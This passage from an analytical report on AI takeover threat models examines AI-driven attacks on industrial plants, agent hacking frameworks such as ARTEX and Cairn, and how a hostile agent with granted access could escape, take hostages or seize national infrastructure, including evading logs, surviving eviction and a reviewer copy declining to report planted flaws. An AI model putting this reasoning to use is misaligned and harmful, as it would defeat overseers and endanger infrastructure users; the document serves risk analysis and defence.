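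The completions show that a model can get through office-style systems and finish an attack on simulated industrial ones in a single run without help, but not that it could do this at a real plant. A simulated process behaves only as programmed, and there are no operators to notice an odd reading and intervene at the pump. Newer models have since beaten Zero Energy, a harder office network, so they would probably have less trouble with the sections that stopped the first Mythos Preview. It is still unclear how they would handle an unfamiliar plant.

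### Tests on laboratory equipment

Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, tested AI models on real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia contains a mock factory with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight of the company's objectives. For the last, a model found the arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. The models had received only the networks' address ranges, with no engineering documents or advice about OT. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

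The models also worked out much about the factory on their own. One identified a device as critical to electrical safety and found a possible way to interfere with it. Another altered the wrong version of the control-room display, found that nothing had changed, then located the right version and took over the screens. It also recognised that it could send commands to controllers while showing the operators false readings, in which case the operators might not know that they needed to take over by hand.

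This is the best public evidence that AI can meet the fifth requirement, because a model chose real equipment and moved it. But moving a robotic arm takes much less understanding than damaging a turbine, and the models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. People had to approve any physical action. In one run, a local setting stopped a model from starting a motor remotely, a small example of how a plant's physical arrangement can protect it. Help Net Security does not name the models or say how many runs failed, so the success rate is unknown.

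An earlier project, in summer 2025, used a more relevant kind of plant. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 attack a physical model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, PNNL estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. When a tool the researchers had supplied failed to get past a Windows protection, Claude switched to another known method.

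The aim was to help defenders, who can replay an attack after each change to see whether the change worked. According to PNNL (2026), the AI agent, ALOHA, reconstructs an attack from a report of it. The project therefore shows that a model can quickly reproduce an attack that someone has already devised. It provides little evidence about whether the model could devise one for an unfamiliar plant, and the resourcefulness that Anthropic highlights was in the Windows part.

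Researchers at the security company Forescout got a similar result on a smaller scale. They used Claude to adapt a known flaw in an industrial controller to another device, but still saw significant hurdles to such an attack without human guidance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Independent figures may come from Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI agents in power systems announced in the US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

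### Attack plans without an attack

In October 2026, the security company Frenos reported that three AI models had produced workable plans for attacking industrial systems in about 90% of attempts. The study consisted of 16,980 tests, which Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down into 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives the results for individual models, which Frenos did not name:

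| Models | Complete plans that worked |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos told each model what the target was, what access it already had, which actions were available and what it had to achieve. The model then had to put the actions in an order that would reach the goal in a simulation. Attackers have to do this too, but Frenos had already done much of the difficult work of attacking a plant, such as finding out what is there and what can be done to it. Frenos said that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and that the study did not show that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

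The other frontier models may have trailed the best three because they planned badly or because they refused some of the tasks. Outsiders cannot check because they don't know which models Frenos tested. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) even applies the label "frontier" only to the three weaker models. Frenos is also a security vendor, so alarming results help it sell protection.

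According to Key4biz, Frenos separately counted how many attack paths a model completed at least once and how often its attempts succeeded. A low success rate may matter less for planning than for an attack, because an AI can write twenty plans in private and use the best one. But to tell which is best, it would need an accurate simulation of the plant, which Frenos supplied in its test.

### The water utility in Monterrey

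In the best-documented real case, the AI did not reach any industrial equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and an OpenAI model to steal data from several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit Security discovered the campaign and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts.

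The attacker was already inside the utility's office network and asked Claude to explore it. Within hours, Claude found a server linking the office network to the industrial side and identified it as important, although nobody had given it any information about industrial systems. It read the supplier's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

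The case is good evidence that a model can recognise a way into a plant. Claude supplied this knowledge to someone who had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. The case is not evidence about physical effects, because the attack did not get past a password. It is unclear how much Claude decided for itself. Dragos says Claude identified and analysed the gateway independently, while Help Net Security writes that Claude tried the passwords after an instruction to attack. GPT-4.1 seems to have played a minor part, since OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used it to analyse and summarise stolen material.

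Dragos concludes that current models do not give attackers new abilities specific to OT, but make it easier for intruders to notice OT. This conclusion deserves some trust because it plays down what the AI could do, even though Dragos sells products for monitoring industrial networks, recommends such monitoring in its account, and could gain from frightening customers. The conclusion applies to the models of early 2026, which were probably weaker than those in Booz Allen's laboratory.

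### Equipment left open to the internet

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers in American factories, power companies and waterworks. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) says the attackers look for controllers reachable from the internet that run old software or lack proper passwords. The scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, can read and change data on the controllers. The agencies believe the attackers are probably exploring and practising so they can disrupt equipment later. The targeted models include controllers made for safety functions, so an attacker may also be able to reach some of the systems meant to limit damage.

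The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, reads the advisory as describing mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction. Siemens said the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie. News reports made the activity sound more like widespread sabotage. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* described AI malware hitting American infrastructure on an unprecedented scale.

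Attackers have caused physical disruption elsewhere, but the public evidence doesn't connect it to AI. Help Net Security reported in October that over six months attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody had publicly attributed these incidents to AI. TechRadar reported signs of Iranian involvement in a July attack on the control equipment of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and did not connect that attack to AI either.

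Exposed controllers are so easy to attack that AI may add little. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies link to Iran has been reaching them through the manufacturers' own software, without any exploit, and has falsified what operators see on their screens. A model good enough to succeed in Booz Allen's laboratory could presumably do the same, but this would reveal little about how it would fare at a plant with separate networks, strong passwords and people watching for intruders. Many more people seem to look at exposed controllers than try to tamper with them. Over three months in late 2025, Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses, but all the attempts to change data came from one machine.

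### Whether expertise is still scarce

Attacks that damage industrial equipment have been rare partly because few people understand both hacking and machinery. The five agencies think AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write attack scripts for industrial systems. Rahul Powar, who runs the security company Red Sift, went further, saying in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* that AI was lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero". The Monterrey attacker is an odd example of this because the attacker did not get in.

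An older view was that AI would mostly help attackers who were already skilled. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, predicted that advanced attackers could use machine learning to model an industrial process and so fail less often, while less sophisticated attackers would gain nothing from this. That prediction was about models trained on a plant's data, which an attacker has to obtain first. A language model already has general knowledge of industrial systems, and the Monterrey case suggests that beginners can benefit from it.

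People who work with industrial systems, however, stress how much a model cannot know about a particular plant. Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, a security vendor's blog post, points out that a model has no eyes, ears or hands in the plant, so it needs help to understand what normal operation looks like. A stuck valve or a bypass that someone fitted last week may not appear in any document. Physical resilience is another obstacle, because an AI cannot override a valve that only a person can turn, however much it knows about the plant.

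The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. Models have read the textbooks and manuals that describe how compressors and common types of controller work. What a controller does at a particular plant is recorded in the plant's own files, and attackers have already copied such files from exposed controllers. An AI that obtained them could probably read them faster than any engineer. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory learned a lot without such files, by exploring. So general engineering knowledge is no longer very scarce, and knowledge of a particular plant depends increasingly on access to its systems. Experience of how a real process behaves when someone pushes it outside its limits is harder to replace, because an attacker can rarely practise on the plant.

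An AI might cause an outage without understanding the plant it attacks. Infobae notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. However, the AI couldn't count on causing an outage, and it would have a weak bargaining position if it held the plant hostage and then caused more damage than it threatened, or none.

### One plant and a national system

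Present models can probably meet the requirement in a simple form at one poorly protected plant. Without an expert to guide them, they could find the controllers, work out roughly what some of them do, and stop or start equipment. Nobody has shown that a model can do this at one well-protected plant with operators on duty. The success rate there is probably well below the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved on "Cooling Tower", although newer models should do better than it did. Damaging a chosen machine is harder still, because the AI would have to predict how the process and its safety systems would react, and might have only one chance. A convincing test would put a model in an unfamiliar plant with a trained crew on duty, specify the intended effect in advance, and count how often the model achieved it on the first attempt.

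AI is much further from being able to attack a national system than a single plant. Suppose an AI had an independent 30% chance of producing the effect it wanted at each of ten plants. It would almost certainly succeed at least once, which might be enough for a hostage-taker, but it would succeed at seven or more only about 1% of the time. Choosing plants that use the same controllers would help only somewhat, because each plant runs its own program on them.

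Blacking out a country for a few hours would be easier than running its infrastructure. Widespread outages could overwhelm the crews who restore power by hand. This was less of a problem in Ukraine, where most of the country still had electricity. To run the infrastructure, the AI would have to keep thousands of sites working while stopping their staff from switching to manual control, and no published test comes close to that. The engineering work might be the easier part for an AI with enough computing power, since it could assign a copy of itself to each plant. Each copy would still need access to its plant and accurate information about what was happening there.

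## Whether many shallow attacks can replace a few deep ones

The sixth requirement is to act against many operators at once. In autumn 2026, attackers used AI agents against hundreds of organisations within weeks, mostly through familiar weaknesses. An attacker who breaches only one target in twelve can still breach a hundred by trying 1,200. This could help an AI take over if any hundred targets would do, but it may not if the AI needs specific ones.

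### Why attackers used to ignore most targets

Most people who neglect their security still escape harm. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) attributes this to the cost of attacking them. A scalable attack costs about the same however many people it reaches. Sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people, and each has to be worth more than average. If the attacker wants money, that excludes almost everyone. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%.

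An attack can therefore be easy and still not worth making. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of getting into a bank account by knowing the name of the customer's dog. This might work occasionally, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the attacker could gain.

AI agents make it much cheaper to work on each target. One hacker using a framework called Cairn spent about $5,000 attacking more than 1,200 websites, or roughly $4 per site. Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. A person working 23 hours on each site at $50 an hour would cost $1,150 per attempt. With one success in twelve attempts, each breach would cost almost $14,000, compared with about $50 for the agents. At $50 per breach, a thief may well profit from attacking small online shops, which are rarely worth $14,000 to break into.

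Florian Roth of Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security that obscurity no longer protects an organisation. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, he says, but agents make it practical to search anyone's forgotten web addresses, old interfaces and published code. Owners can also use agents to search their own systems, but not the systems they have forgotten.

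Attacking each target still costs money, however. At $4 each, a million attempts would cost $4 million, so an attacker needs some reason to think the targets are worth it.

### How ARTEX and Cairn work

ARTEX is free software that runs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. An operator names a target and an objective in ordinary language. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), the software divides the objective into tasks and gives them to specialised agents, which use existing security tools and choose their next steps based on the results. The operator can watch on a dashboard and step in. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects one from a company such as DeepSeek, Anthropic or OpenAI.

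A developer calling himself Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. The FBI's 13 November alert, which reported the intrusions that took under three hours, said attackers had used ARTEX since at least August. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that the alert also describes ARTEX as particularly effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and the servers behind mobile apps. These are the systems Roth expects cheap agents to find.

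Cairn works in a simpler loop. The model reviews what it has established so far, chooses one action and runs it, and the software records the result as a new fact. The loop repeats until the model decides it has reached the goal or runs out of options.

### The campaigns of autumn 2026

| Campaign | Targets tried | Targets breached | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn, mainly online shops | Over 1,200 sites | Over 100 companies | About 8% |
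| Cairn, suspected Chinese espionage | At least 19 organisations | 10 | About 53% |
| ARTEX, Vapor Panda | Over 200 organisations | 9 confirmed, or about 140 | About 4% or 70% |
| ARTEX, ConnectWise customers | Over 2,250 | At least 162 | Unclear |

The first campaign became public because its operator left a Cairn installation exposed online. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen such installations and could watch the hackers work. Reuters described the busiest of these hackers in a story that NDTV ran as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The hacker's instructions totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters. In one case, the agents found no weakness in a company's main application, so they looked for related systems, found a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, got in through a subtle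 flaw.

Many of the breaches may have been shallow. One victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site that an outside supplier ran for it. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out that the cost is Fagerland's estimate, not a confirmed bill.

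The second Cairn campaign had a much higher success rate, but its operators chose their targets and sometimes prepared the attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that one task came with shared passwords for several of the target's offices. When an attack failed, the attackers sometimes tried again with a stronger model. Unit 42, the research team that investigated, thinks AI increased the number of attacks and the range of systems they covered, but not the complexity of the attacks.

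Vapor Panda, which the security company CrowdStrike considers a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that at nine of them, the group did something after breaking in, such as installing a hidden access tool. However, CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that about 140 targets, roughly 70%, were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. Nine is therefore a firm minimum, and many of the 140 break-ins may have gone no further than the first machine.

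In the ConnectWise case, attackers stole a credential belonging to a backup service whose customers had given it broad access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. According to Microsoft, the attackers tried to access more than 2,250 customers' accounts, making up to 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the FBI said in its alert that the compromise had enabled access to all of these customers, but other reports of the alert describe attempted sign-ins. Microsoft said that most attempts had failed, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026).

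The count of 162 breached customers comes from another observer, the security company Huntress. Huntress could not check all 2,250, so 162 divided by 2,250, or 7%, is not a real success rate. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that Huntress later found almost 1,000 customers with sign-in activity from the attackers' address and over 300 successes, which suggests a rate nearer 30% among the customers Huntress could see.

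People still chose the targets in all these campaigns. Fagerland thinks the agents he watched could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without help, but Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group sees no evidence yet of hacking with no human in the loop, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Both could be right if a person sets the goal and then leaves the agents alone.

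A person who has to help with each intrusion can manage only a limited number of them. Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points and supplied the agents with old keys from a Greek government mail server. An AI attacker could use a copy of itself to do the operator's job at each target, if its judgement was good enough.

### Any, some or all

The first Cairn campaign's 8% is a convenient rate for working out what breadth can achieve, although it is probably too high for attacks on power companies. Suppose an AI attacks 20 operators and has an independent 8% chance at each. It fails at all of them with a probability of 0.92^20, or about 19%, so it succeeds somewhere about 81% of the time. Its chances fall quickly if it needs more of them:

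| Operators the attacker needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 20 | 81% |
| At least 3 of 20 | 21% |
| At least 11 of 20 | About 1 in 14 million |
| All 20 | Practically zero (about 10^-22) |

To get all 20 even half the time, the AI would need a success rate of almost 97% at each operator.

An AI that needs to breach any 20 operators can make up for a low success rate by attacking more of them. With 320 attempts at the same 8% success rate, it would breach at least 20 operators about 90% of the time, and at $4 per attempt this would cost about $1,300. Attacking more targets is therefore a good substitute for skill when targets are interchangeable and plentiful.

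Many shallow attacks are a poor substitute for a deep one when the AI needs a particular target. An average success rate of 8% probably means that some websites had a weakness the agents could find and many had none, rather than that every website had an 8% chance of being hacked. Attacking one of the stronger sites a hundred times might then achieve nothing.

### When targets fall together

These calculations assume that success at one target is independent of success at another. This was clearly false for ConnectWise's customers, because the same stolen credential worked wherever a customer had approved the backup service. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) describes sign-ins a few seconds apart, in a fixed order, as if a script were working through a list.

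Suppose all 20 operators in the example use the same supplier, and the AI has an 8% chance of compromising it. If the supplier's access works at every operator, the AI breaches all 20 of them 8% of the time and none otherwise. The average number of breaches is still 1.6, but the chance of breaching all 20 rises from practically zero to 8%, while the chance of breaching at least one falls from 81% to 8%. Attacking through a shared supplier therefore greatly improves the odds for an attacker who needs to breach every operator, but worsens them for an attacker who needs only one breach.

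But the access has to work almost everywhere. If it worked at each operator 95% of the time, the AI's chance of getting all 20 would drop from 8% to about 3% (0.08 × 0.95^20). If it worked 30% of the time, which is closer to what Huntress saw, the AI's chance would be practically zero again.

The supplier also determines which targets the attacker can reach. Huntress saw a separate set of attempts against 16 organisations in fields such as national security and critical minerals. The attempts failed because most of the 16 did not use ConnectWise, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

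Defenders can also close a shared way in for everyone at once. When ConnectWise cancelled the stolen credential, it stopped working at every customer. However, at one customer somebody had already used another ConnectWise application to add new credentials that would last until 2028, so cancelling the original would not have kept them out. When each victim has a different weakness, as the online shops probably did, defenders have no single thing to cancel, and a warning from one victim is less useful to the others.

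Warnings matter most if the AI attacks its targets one after another. Suppose each attempt on the 20 independent operators has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that protects all those remaining. The AI's chance of breaching at least one then falls from 81% to about 45%. If it attacks all 20 at once, the alarm comes too late and the chance stays at 81%. The main sweep of ConnectWise customers that Huntress recorded took less than two and a half hours, and Huntress raised the alarm publicly the next day.

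Attacking many places at once may also overwhelm the people who respond. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, drew on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs and found that companies had built their response teams for one incident at a time. If several operators under attack at the same time rely on the same outside specialists, some will have to wait.

### Which scenarios breadth can serve

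| Scenario class | Targets the AI needs | How much breadth helps |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Any that supply money or computing power, with replacements for those it loses | A great deal, once the AI is outside its developer |
| Data-centre control | One company's machines | Little, except as a way to find a weak supplier |
| Hostage-taking | A few operators out of many | It helps to find weak operators, but not to control their equipment |
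| National seizure | Most of the important operators, at the same time | Little, unless they share a supplier |

Many shallow attacks help most with getting money and computing power. An escaped AI can steal money from anyone, and it can replace a stolen account that stops working. Amazon has seen criminals do something similar with ARTEX. According to The Vanguard USA, they stole keys to AI models and used them to run the agents that searched for more keys, an operation that Amazon called self-sustaining.

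Replacing lost accounts need not be expensive. Suppose an AI needs 20 working accounts and loses 10% of them each day. It has to replace two a day, which takes an average of 25 attempts at an 8% success rate. At $4 per attempt, that costs $100 a day.

The real cost could be much higher, because a breach doesn't always yield something useful. Check Point, a security company, examined an ARTEX operation that stole more than 300 certificates for signing iPhone apps, and only three of them passed its checks. A hacked shop's web server also usually lacks the chips to run a large model. An escaped AI would probably find it easier to steal money from many small victims and rent suitable machines than to assemble them from what it hacked. Stealing enough money looks feasible. In September, the security company Gambit documented a campaign in which attackers with AI agents breached 25 companies and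 took at least 600,000 credit card records, though turning card numbers into rented computers would take further fraud.

Taking control of data centres is nearly the opposite case, because breaching a thousand other companies does not give the AI access to its developer's servers. The AI can still try many ways into that one company, including through suppliers, but the same security team defends against all of them.

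For hostage-taking, attacking many targets makes it much easier to find a victim. An AI that attacked 100 utilities with an 8% chance of success against each would get into at least three about 99% of the time. But getting into a utility's website or office network doesn't by itself produce a physical effect. If one break-in in 20 led to a physical effect the AI had chosen, the success rate per utility would drop from 8% to 0.4%. The AI would then cause at least one such effect about a third of the time, and three or more less than 1% of the time. The one in 20 is an assumption, and no published ARTEX or Cairn campaign provides a better estimate, because none of those described here involved control of industrial equipment.

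Small utilities with exposed equipment would be much easier to attack. In July, an attack with no reported link to AI hit the control equipment of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, which suggests that an attacker can disrupt many small utilities at once. An AI that threatened small towns' water might have enough leverage to bargain.

Seizing a country this way would be much harder. A broad, shallow attack breaks into the worst-protected operators, which probably don't supply most of the electricity. An AI that broke into 8% of a country's power companies might therefore affect far fewer than 8% of the customers. Concentrating on the few companies that the others depend on would not solve this, because the AI would then have to break into those particular companies.

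An attack through a shared supplier is more plausible. For example, if many operators relied on the same company to maintain their control systems remotely, an AI that took over that company's access could reach them all in one day. Breaking into such a supplier would probably require a deep attack, because its customers have good reason to insist on strong security, but one poorly protected password might also be enough. ConnectWise has not explained how the attackers got its credential, so the case does not show which way in is more typical.

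## Access that AI agents are given

ConnectWise's customers had let an outside service into their Microsoft 365 accounts, so attackers who stole the service's credential got the same access. Companies now give AI agents this kind of access. An agent with a working account does not need to break in, so it needs less hacking ability than an outside attacker to do the same damage.

### What access replaces

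Suppose an agent has an ordinary employee's account at one organisation and secretly wants to take control.

| Requirement | What its access replaces | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entering well-defended networks | All of the work at that organisation | Get into every other organisation |
| 2. Unknown flaws in many products | Much of it, if the account already reaches what it wants | Find a way past the limits of its account |
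| 3. A plan lasting weeks | The organisation keeps it running and stores its notes | Stick to a hidden plan while doing its assigned work |
| 4. Staying undetected, surviving eviction | Its activity looks like ordinary work | Have somewhere else to run when the owner cancels the account |
| 5. Controlled physical effects | Little, unless the account reaches the controls | Understand the plant and deal with its safety systems |
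| 6. Many operators at once | Nothing, unless other operators use the same agent | Repeat the attack elsewhere |
| 7. No human operators, own compute and money | The organisation supplies both | Replace them once the organisation stops |

Causing physical effects, surviving eviction and reaching many operators remain largely unsolved problems for this agent. Eviction may even be harder for it to survive than for an unknown intruder, because the owner knows which account to cancel. Being given access therefore replaces most of the hacking needed to control a developer's data centre, but taking over a country would still require solving all three problems.

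The agent may also have to hack its way beyond its own account. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise on AISI's research platform in which agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that researchers should not see. The successful route to other users' data took five steps, and one model found it for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alert system flagged nothing, while a more advanced one detected some of the agents' more aggressive behaviour. However, the exercise covered only one platform, and nobody was trying to throw the agents out.

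### Inside AI developers

AI developers give their agents a great deal of responsibility. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into the shared code its products run on, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

An agent can write code without having permission to merge it. If a person reads and understands every change, an agent that writes 80% of the code controls much less than 80% of the result. But the amount of code merged per engineer began to climb in 2025 after four flat years, so each person has more to check. Anthropic also uses Claude to review code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (the headline figure is higher than Anthropic's own figure for merged code), Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind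 past incidents on its chat website. Those bugs were honest mistakes, and a flaw that a capable AI planted on purpose would presumably be harder to spot. A reviewer that was a copy of the same AI might also choose not to report it.

Agents at AI developers also do work that people would rarely have time to do. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. An organisation that relies on an agent for this much work would lose a lot by withdrawing its access on suspicion alone.

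### At other companies and at utilities

Agents have spread unevenly outside AI developers. In early 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported Anthropic usage data showing that software developers were the first to use agents at scale and that other industries were only starting. Anthropic later found that the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

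These figures come from records of what people did, so they are more reliable than surveys that ask managers whether they have "adopted agents". But they measure use, not permissions. A programmer might run an agent all day on a copy of a project that it can't publish, while an agent that works for five minutes a week might be able to delete a company's backups. There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many companies let agents administer their cloud systems or approve payments.

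How long an agent works alone roughly indicates how closely people supervise it. Claude Code's median stretch of working alone was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. So most agents worked in short bursts, although a person who sends the next instruction hasn't necessarily checked the agent's previous work.

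Even less is known about the access agents have at utilities. Six government security agencies wrote in May 2026 that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but gave no figures. Their examples are procurement, customer support and software updates, none of which takes place in a control room. An agent that pays a power company's invoices cannot open a breaker. It might still find a route from the office network to the plant, as Claude did for the attacker in Monterrey, but it would then face the same passwords and safety systems as any other intruder.

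### What the security agencies would withhold

The six agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, set out their advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. They would withhold or restrict several permissions:

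| Permission | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access to sensitive data or critical systems | Never grant it | The agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do |
| Resetting systems, sending data outside the network, deleting important records | Require a person's approval each time | Mistakes are costly and hard to reverse |
| Changing its own permissions | Forbid it | Its access could grow beyond what the task needs |
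| Altering or deleting logs | Keep logs out of its reach, and have a person review requests to delete them | Investigators need a record of what it did |
| Passwords and keys that stay valid indefinitely | Issue ones that expire when the job is done | Someone who steals them can pose as the agent |

Much of this advice is about outsiders who exploit an agent. In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security specialists call an agent misused this way a "confused deputy".

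The same restrictions would limit an agent that was hostile from the start. The agencies acknowledge that some AI systems have hidden their abilities or intentions, and that agents may behave differently during testing. They also warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, which makes human approval less useful when a person has hundreds of requests to review. In August, after an agent had gone beyond what its user approved, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice against broad access.

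This guidance is voluntary, and some of the most important agents clearly fall outside it, because writing most of an AI developer's code is not a low-risk task.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Binance's account, summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), an engineer installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool in June. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September, they used a fake recruitment process to get another employee to download malware disguised as a coding test.

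On 20 October, the attackers began using the AI tool, together with the second employee's computer, to take control of two more engineers' devices. One of these devices had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026), they launched the theft from one engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the other.

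The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, and North Korea denies it. Binance is the only source for the AI tool's role. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company as listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, and reports that Binance has since rebuilt its AI tools and plans to have outside experts review the incident. Press accounts of Binance's report don't explain what the tool was for, whether it was an agent, or whether the attackers misused its existing permissions or exploited a flaw in it.

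If the tool's own permissions let the attackers reach the other engineers' machines, this is a real case of the confused deputy that the agencies had warned of six months earlier. Even then, it was only one step in a five-month campaign that people directed. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, said the other steps needed no language model and listed overly broad deployment permissions among them. Binance might therefore have prevented the theft by limiting what its engineers' accounts could do, whatever the AI tool's permissions were.

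### Whether an insider still has to hack

Some people think that an AI that has been given access to systems would need almost no hacking skill to take over, so tests of how well AIs break into networks measure the wrong thing. Others reply that permissions are fragmented, logged and revocable, so an AI inside one organisation would still have to hack into many others.

Fragmentation is a serious obstacle if the AI has to attack each organisation separately. Suppose it needs five steps to get beyond its account, as on AISI's platform, and each step has a 20% chance of setting off an alert that stops it. It would succeed at one organisation about 33% of the time (0.8^5). If it had to attack ten such organisations, it would succeed at all of them only about once in 70,000 tries.

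A hostile AI would need to do less hacking if many organisations used the same model. Suppose 1,000 power companies use agents that run on one model, and 2% of them let the agent reach their control systems. The model would then have access to 20 companies' controls without any hacking. That could be enough to take hostages, but it would fall well short of seizing a country unless those 20 companies supplied most of the electricity. The 2% is an assumption, and measuring the true figure would do more to settle this part of the dispute than another test of hacking skill.

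Logs help only if someone recognises the suspicious activity in them. The basic alert system on AISI's platform missed the agents entirely, and an agent that administers servers would look even less suspicious there than one posing as a researcher. An agent that has never had permission to touch a control system is easier to catch, because any attempt to touch one is suspicious. Narrow permissions therefore make logs more useful and limit the damage an agent can do.

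Revoking an agent's access helps less when its actions can't be undone. The thieves who stole from Binance moved 233 million units of one currency in four minutes. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* reports that they could still transfer some funds after the exchange had halted withdrawals. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted $2.85 billion, or about 45% of the total. Revoking access works better against an AI that needs lasting control.

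An AI developer can also usually cut off every copy of an agent that runs on its servers. If the copies at 20 power companies turned hostile, the developer could stop all of them at once, which nobody can do to 20 separate groups of human hackers. This safeguard would fail if the AI had already taken control of the developer's systems. Giving an agent access to an AI developer's systems is therefore more dangerous than giving it the same access at a single utility, even though the developer has no pumps or breakers to attack.

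## Estimating how fast the gap is closing

An AI still has to hack to get access that its owners haven't given it. Researchers usually measure how fast this skill is improving by the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Recent estimates put its doubling time at four to six months. We can use that rate to predict roughly when models will reach a given test score, but it is a much less reliable guide to when an AI could seize infrastructure.

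### How testers build a time horizon

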